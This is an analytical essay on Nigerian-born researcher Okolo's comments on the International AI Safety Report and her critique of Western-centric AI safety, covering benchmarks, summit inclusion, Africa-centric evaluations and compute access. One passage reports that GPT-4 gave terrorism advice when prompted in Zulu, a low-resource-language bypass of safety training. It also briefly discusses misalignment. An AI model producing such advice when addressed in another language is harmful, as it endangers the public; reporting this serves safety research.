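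The new edition's account of how developers build models describes data labelling as a labour-intensive stage that could be affected by changes in wages or in the rules on cross-border contracts. The account doesn't discuss the labellers' job security or mental health.

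## Okolo's public comments on the report and on AI safety

Okolo has said little in public about the International AI Safety Report, but her comments on it are favourable. She has said much more about AI safety as a field and is often harsh about it. These criticisms rarely mention the report, so they shouldn't be taken as criticism of the report itself.

### What she has said about the report

Okolo's longest comment on the report is the September 2024 Brookings article in which she described her own contribution. She says the interim report shows the need for wider international cooperation on defining and reducing AI's risks. For the final version, she calls for a concerted effort to include governments, researchers and civil society advocates from the Global South.

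Okolo is asking for this in AI cooperation generally. She mentions the final report in the same sentence but doesn't quite ask Bengio to change who writes or reviews it. She doesn't criticize the report's methods or balance in the article, which is unsurprising because she helped write the report.

The case for cooperation seems to be Okolo's own conclusion, since the report makes no policy recommendations. The article's last line does refer readers to the report for "recommendations from experts around the world", but an editor may have added that.

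Okolo's only known comment on the full report is a paragraph in a May 2025 policy brief, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) note that representatives from Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya advised on the report, summarise its main categories of risk, and cite it for the point that no current technique can fully resolve the harms AI already causes. They treat the report as an authority and don't criticise it.

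Okolo doesn't mention the 2026 edition of the report in her article on that year's India summit, though it would have been relevant. She may have discussed it elsewhere. For example, Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* lists her as a speaker at a roundtable on safe and trusted AI.

### Her criticism of AI safety

In February 2025, the month after the full report came out, Okolo launched a series of Brookings commentaries on AI safety in the Global Majority. The opening essay, *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025), doesn't mention the report by name. In it, she defines AI safety broadly enough to include both biased algorithms and threats to humanity's existence, but argues that the dominant discussion is Western-centric and often favours "abstract future scenarios" over harms that marginalised people already face.

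Part of her evidence concerns benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. She names MMLU, which the full report also criticises as US-centric, along with TruthfulQA and SuperGLUE, which she says favour knowledge of American law, politics and culture. She also credits researchers who have built tests for African languages, Arabic and Indonesian culture.

Okolo tallied government attendance at the AI summits in "AI safety is a misnomer without Global Majority inclusion", a 2025 article in the print *AI Action Summit Edition* of Compiler, a nonprofit newsroom. She counts seven low- or middle-income countries among the 27 governments at Bletchley Park in 2023 (26%), and three Global Majority countries among the 20 at Seoul in 2024 (15%).

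Okolo's Bletchley count is too low by her own definition because it leaves out China, which attended and was then an upper-middle-income country. The number should be at least eight. She also counts countries by income for the first summit but by membership of the Global Majority for the second. Even so, governments from poorer countries were a minority at both summits.

Okolo gave a short version of her argument when she opened a webinar on 19 February, published as Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). She said that AI safety narratives often put Western perspectives and technical risk ahead of wider social harms, which results in systems that work poorly in diverse settings. But this emphasis doesn't fully explain the poor performance. Safety researchers with different priorities might have exposed the problem sooner, but they wouldn't have supplied the training text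 those systems lack.

Neither the essay nor the Compiler article measures how safety research is divided between present and future harms. *Whose Safety?* (2026) offers some support for her view, reporting a "complete absence" of attempts to address anti-Blackness in the AI safety literature. But that finding depends on which papers count as safety research, because researchers often publish work on racial bias as fairness research. Okolo also finds fairness research too Western, arguing in Compiler that it concentrates on race and neglects caste, tribe and religion.

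### Her five recommendations

Okolo ends the Brookings essay with five proposals:

1. Governments, research organisations and companies should study the limitations of AI systems in Global Majority countries, using ethnography and participatory design as well as technical tests.
2. Researchers should build benchmarks from local exams, such as the West African Senior School Certificate Examination (WASSCE), Brazil's ENEM and Thailand's medical licensing exam.
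3. Researchers should develop new safety frameworks that draw on more than Western traditions of thought.
4. Governments, philanthropic funders and large technology companies should support Global Majority researchers in building datasets and training models.
5. The safety debate should move beyond exclusive forums such as the AI summits, and governments should track progress on participation openly.

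The exam proposal is the easiest to act on because WASSCE, a school-leaving exam, already has questions with agreed answers on a syllabus that West Africans study. It would be a better test of how useful a model is to a Ghanaian student than the American bar exam, which Okolo says has become a standard test of language models. But a model could get top marks in biology and still give a patient dangerous advice. Most WASSCE papers are also in English, so a good result would be little evidence of how well the model handles Twi or Hausa.

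The proposal for new frameworks is the vaguest, because Okolo doesn't describe what one would contain. It would be hard to design one set of tests for all the meanings of AI safety raised by her webinar panel. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies wanted the term to include data sovereignty, economic resilience and environmental sustainability. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which trains AI safety researchers in Africa, defined it as preventing societal harm from frontier AI systems, including current risks that could grow. Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation said that Latin America has no clear definition of the term and that Spanish may not have a perfect translation.

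### Does the criticism fit the report?

Okolo's complaint that present harms are neglected doesn't apply to either report she helped write, since both cover bias and the AI divide as well as loss of control. The interim report's advisory panel had nominees from 30 countries, more than the number of governments she counted at either summit.

Her complaint about influence fits the report better. Governments chose the panel, and a seat for Kenya's government does not ensure that Kenyan data workers are represented. Companies also reviewed the full report. In *Multilateralism* (Okolo, 2026), an interview for the AI Now Institute, she said she is "very wary" of the technology companies she meets in policy discussions. She has not applied that criticism to the report, and reviewing a draft gives a company much less power than writing one.

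Most of her recommendations tell governments, funders or companies what to do, so they couldn't have appeared in the report. Her criticism would fit the narrower 2026 edition better.

### Severe risks also fall on poorer countries

The best reply to Okolo is that some of the "abstract future scenarios" could hit poorer countries hardest. At Okolo's webinar, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gave the example of scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia. These already involve hundreds of thousands of people, and more capable AI could give them cloned voices, deepfakes and automated phishing. Kraprayoon wanted safety tests to draw on local knowledge of how these criminals work. On this view, paying more attention to Southeast Asia means doing more work on severe risks.

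Okolo has since made a similar argument. In February 2025 she complained that safety discussions focus disproportionately on "speculative existential risks". Three months later, Wiaterek and two co-authors, including Okolo, warned that advanced AI could cause large-scale devastation, "or even human extinction", before its promised benefits arrive. It isn't clear which of the three proposed this warning. They also observed that African leaders seem to have paid more attention to bias than to other risks.

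Like the 2026 edition, the brief treats weak language coverage as a security problem. Its best evidence, which connects the two kinds of risk, is that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu.

Wiaterek and colleagues propose that the new Africa AI Council convene an expert working group and then create a permanent regional task force on AI safety and security. They argue that most African countries would struggle to build this capacity in time on their own. They overstate the case in describing Africa as excluded from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, because Kenya was a member, as Okolo had noted in Compiler.

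Studies of African policy support the brief's concern. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the states it measured. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found that African AI policies focus overwhelmingly on near-term concerns when they address safety at all. Okolo's complaint that future risks crowd out present ones may be fair about international summits, but it doesn't apply to African policy.

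### Safety evaluations for Africa

Okolo and eight co-authors develop this argument in much more detail in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., February 2026). They start from what they call the portability gap, meaning that developers test models mostly in Western settings and the results may not hold elsewhere.

Health care is their main example. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, below the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage. An error that staff at a well-resourced hospital would catch could do much more damage in a clinic short of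 staff and reliable electricity.

The paper compares this to the World Health Organization's malaria eradication campaign, which began in 1955. The campaign used much the same strategy everywhere and succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where health systems were weaker and more people were exposed to the disease.

They define a severe AI risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5% of its GDP. Anthropic and OpenAI put their economic thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars. A $200 billion loss would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but more than 150% of Kenya's. Under the 5% rule, the threshold would be:

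- Britain: 5% × $3.6 trillion = $180 billion
- Kenya: 5% × $130 billion = $6.5 billion
- São Tomé and Príncipe: 5% × $822 million = about $41 million

The rule would barely change the threshold for Britain, but it would include disasters that could cripple a smaller economy. It is a good idea, but it applies only to money, so a small island state would need as many deaths as Nigeria to qualify.

The harm must also be sudden, and it must be harm that would not have happened without frontier AI. Ireri and colleagues would class 1,000 deaths over a decade as a societal impact rather than a severe risk. They reasonably say that slow harms need different methods, but their definition excludes much of what worried Okolo in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues instead that slow harms can be "existential" for the people affected, for example when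 credit scoring quietly shuts informal workers out of finance. A safety institute that adopted only the definition from Ireri and colleagues would not address such cases.

The paper also considers misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Ireri and colleagues conclude that African conditions are more likely to expose failures that could happen anywhere than to create new kinds of failure. This conclusion gives Western developers a good reason to pay for testing in Africa and makes it hard to dismiss alignment as a purely Western concern.

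The argument is mostly conceptual. The figures on electricity and staffing show that African clinics differ from the places where developers test models, but not that a model that passed its tests elsewhere would cause a disaster in those clinics. The paper suggests ways to look for such cases, including structured interviews with experts and comparisons with similar past events.

### Should every country build its own compute?

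Okolo's fourth recommendation includes better access to infrastructure, and her webinar panel disagreed about how countries should get it. Ramlal argued for "digital compute security", meaning reliable access to enough computing power, much as a country needs a secure energy supply. Kraprayoon doubted that every country should spend millions or billions of dollars on its own systems. Data centres take years to build and chips improve quickly, so some centres could be obsolete by the time they open. Export controls might also prevent countries from buying the chips.

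Kraprayoon compared AI to two earlier technologies. If AI is like manufacturing during the industrial revolution, countries need their own factories to catch up. If it is more like mRNA vaccines, a few countries can develop it and the rest need fair access. Kraprayoon acknowledged that vaccines could have reached many regions faster and more equitably.

Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a master's student at the University of New South Wales, replied that the leading AI powers may not be safe to rely on, and that generative AI shapes how people understand the world. Ramlal added that most governments won't let another country process their sensitive data. Kraprayoon suggested keeping such data in secure systems while using foreign models for other work, and pressing for access to compute hosted abroad.

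That compromise seems right for most small countries. The objection about sensitive data strongly supports some local capacity, but not a national version of ChatGPT. It is also consistent with Okolo's recommendation, because she asked for support for researchers, not a data centre in every country.

Okolo didn't take a side as moderator, but in her 2026 interview she was closer to Kraprayoon's caution about big national projects. She urges governments to ask peers what they gained from small language models, compared with a large national model sponsored by OpenAI. Relying on foreign companies for access also has risks. Okolo warns that a company may offer a government low prices for a couple of years, after which the system becomes too expensive to keep.

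### The summits in 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first official AI summit in a Global Majority country. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, published in April, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) welcomed the summit's less Western-centric agenda but argued that companies had too much influence and civil society too little.

Alanoca and Okolo report 600,000 recorded participants at the India summit, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. The India summit was the first that people could attend without an invitation, so these figures are weak evidence of who had influence. They rely instead on accounts from people who were there. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, noted that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and that organisers left civil society groups out of the main discussions on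 the day the technology CEOs attended. The only all-women panel was held in a distant room, in the last slot of the last day.

These are anecdotes, and Nelson spoke on that panel, but they show a weakness in Okolo's earlier method. In 2025, she judged inclusion by counting governments, and attendance is a poor measure of influence. The event in India had a Global Majority host and a huge crowd, yet she found that it sidelined the people she wanted to hear from.

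Alanoca and Okolo also regret that the Paris and India summits moved away from safety and governance towards innovation and national AI champions. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes a similar shift in India, towards the spread and use of AI. Okolo had criticised the earlier summits for defining safety too narrowly. Her regret is consistent with that criticism, because she had asked for a broader safety agenda and the later summits largely dropped the subject.

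The next summit is in Geneva in 2027. Alanoca and Okolo want organisers to choose dates that suit people from different regions, give civil society a part in designing the agenda, and help participants with visas and the cost of travelling to an expensive city. These requests are more specific than Okolo's 2025 call to "democratize safety discourse", and it will be easy to check whether the organisers meet them. Okolo also co-wrote an op-ed for Georgetown University in 2026 with Vidisha Mishra and Imane Bello. They complain in the title that four years have been spent talking about governing AI, and say that Geneva "has to actually do it".
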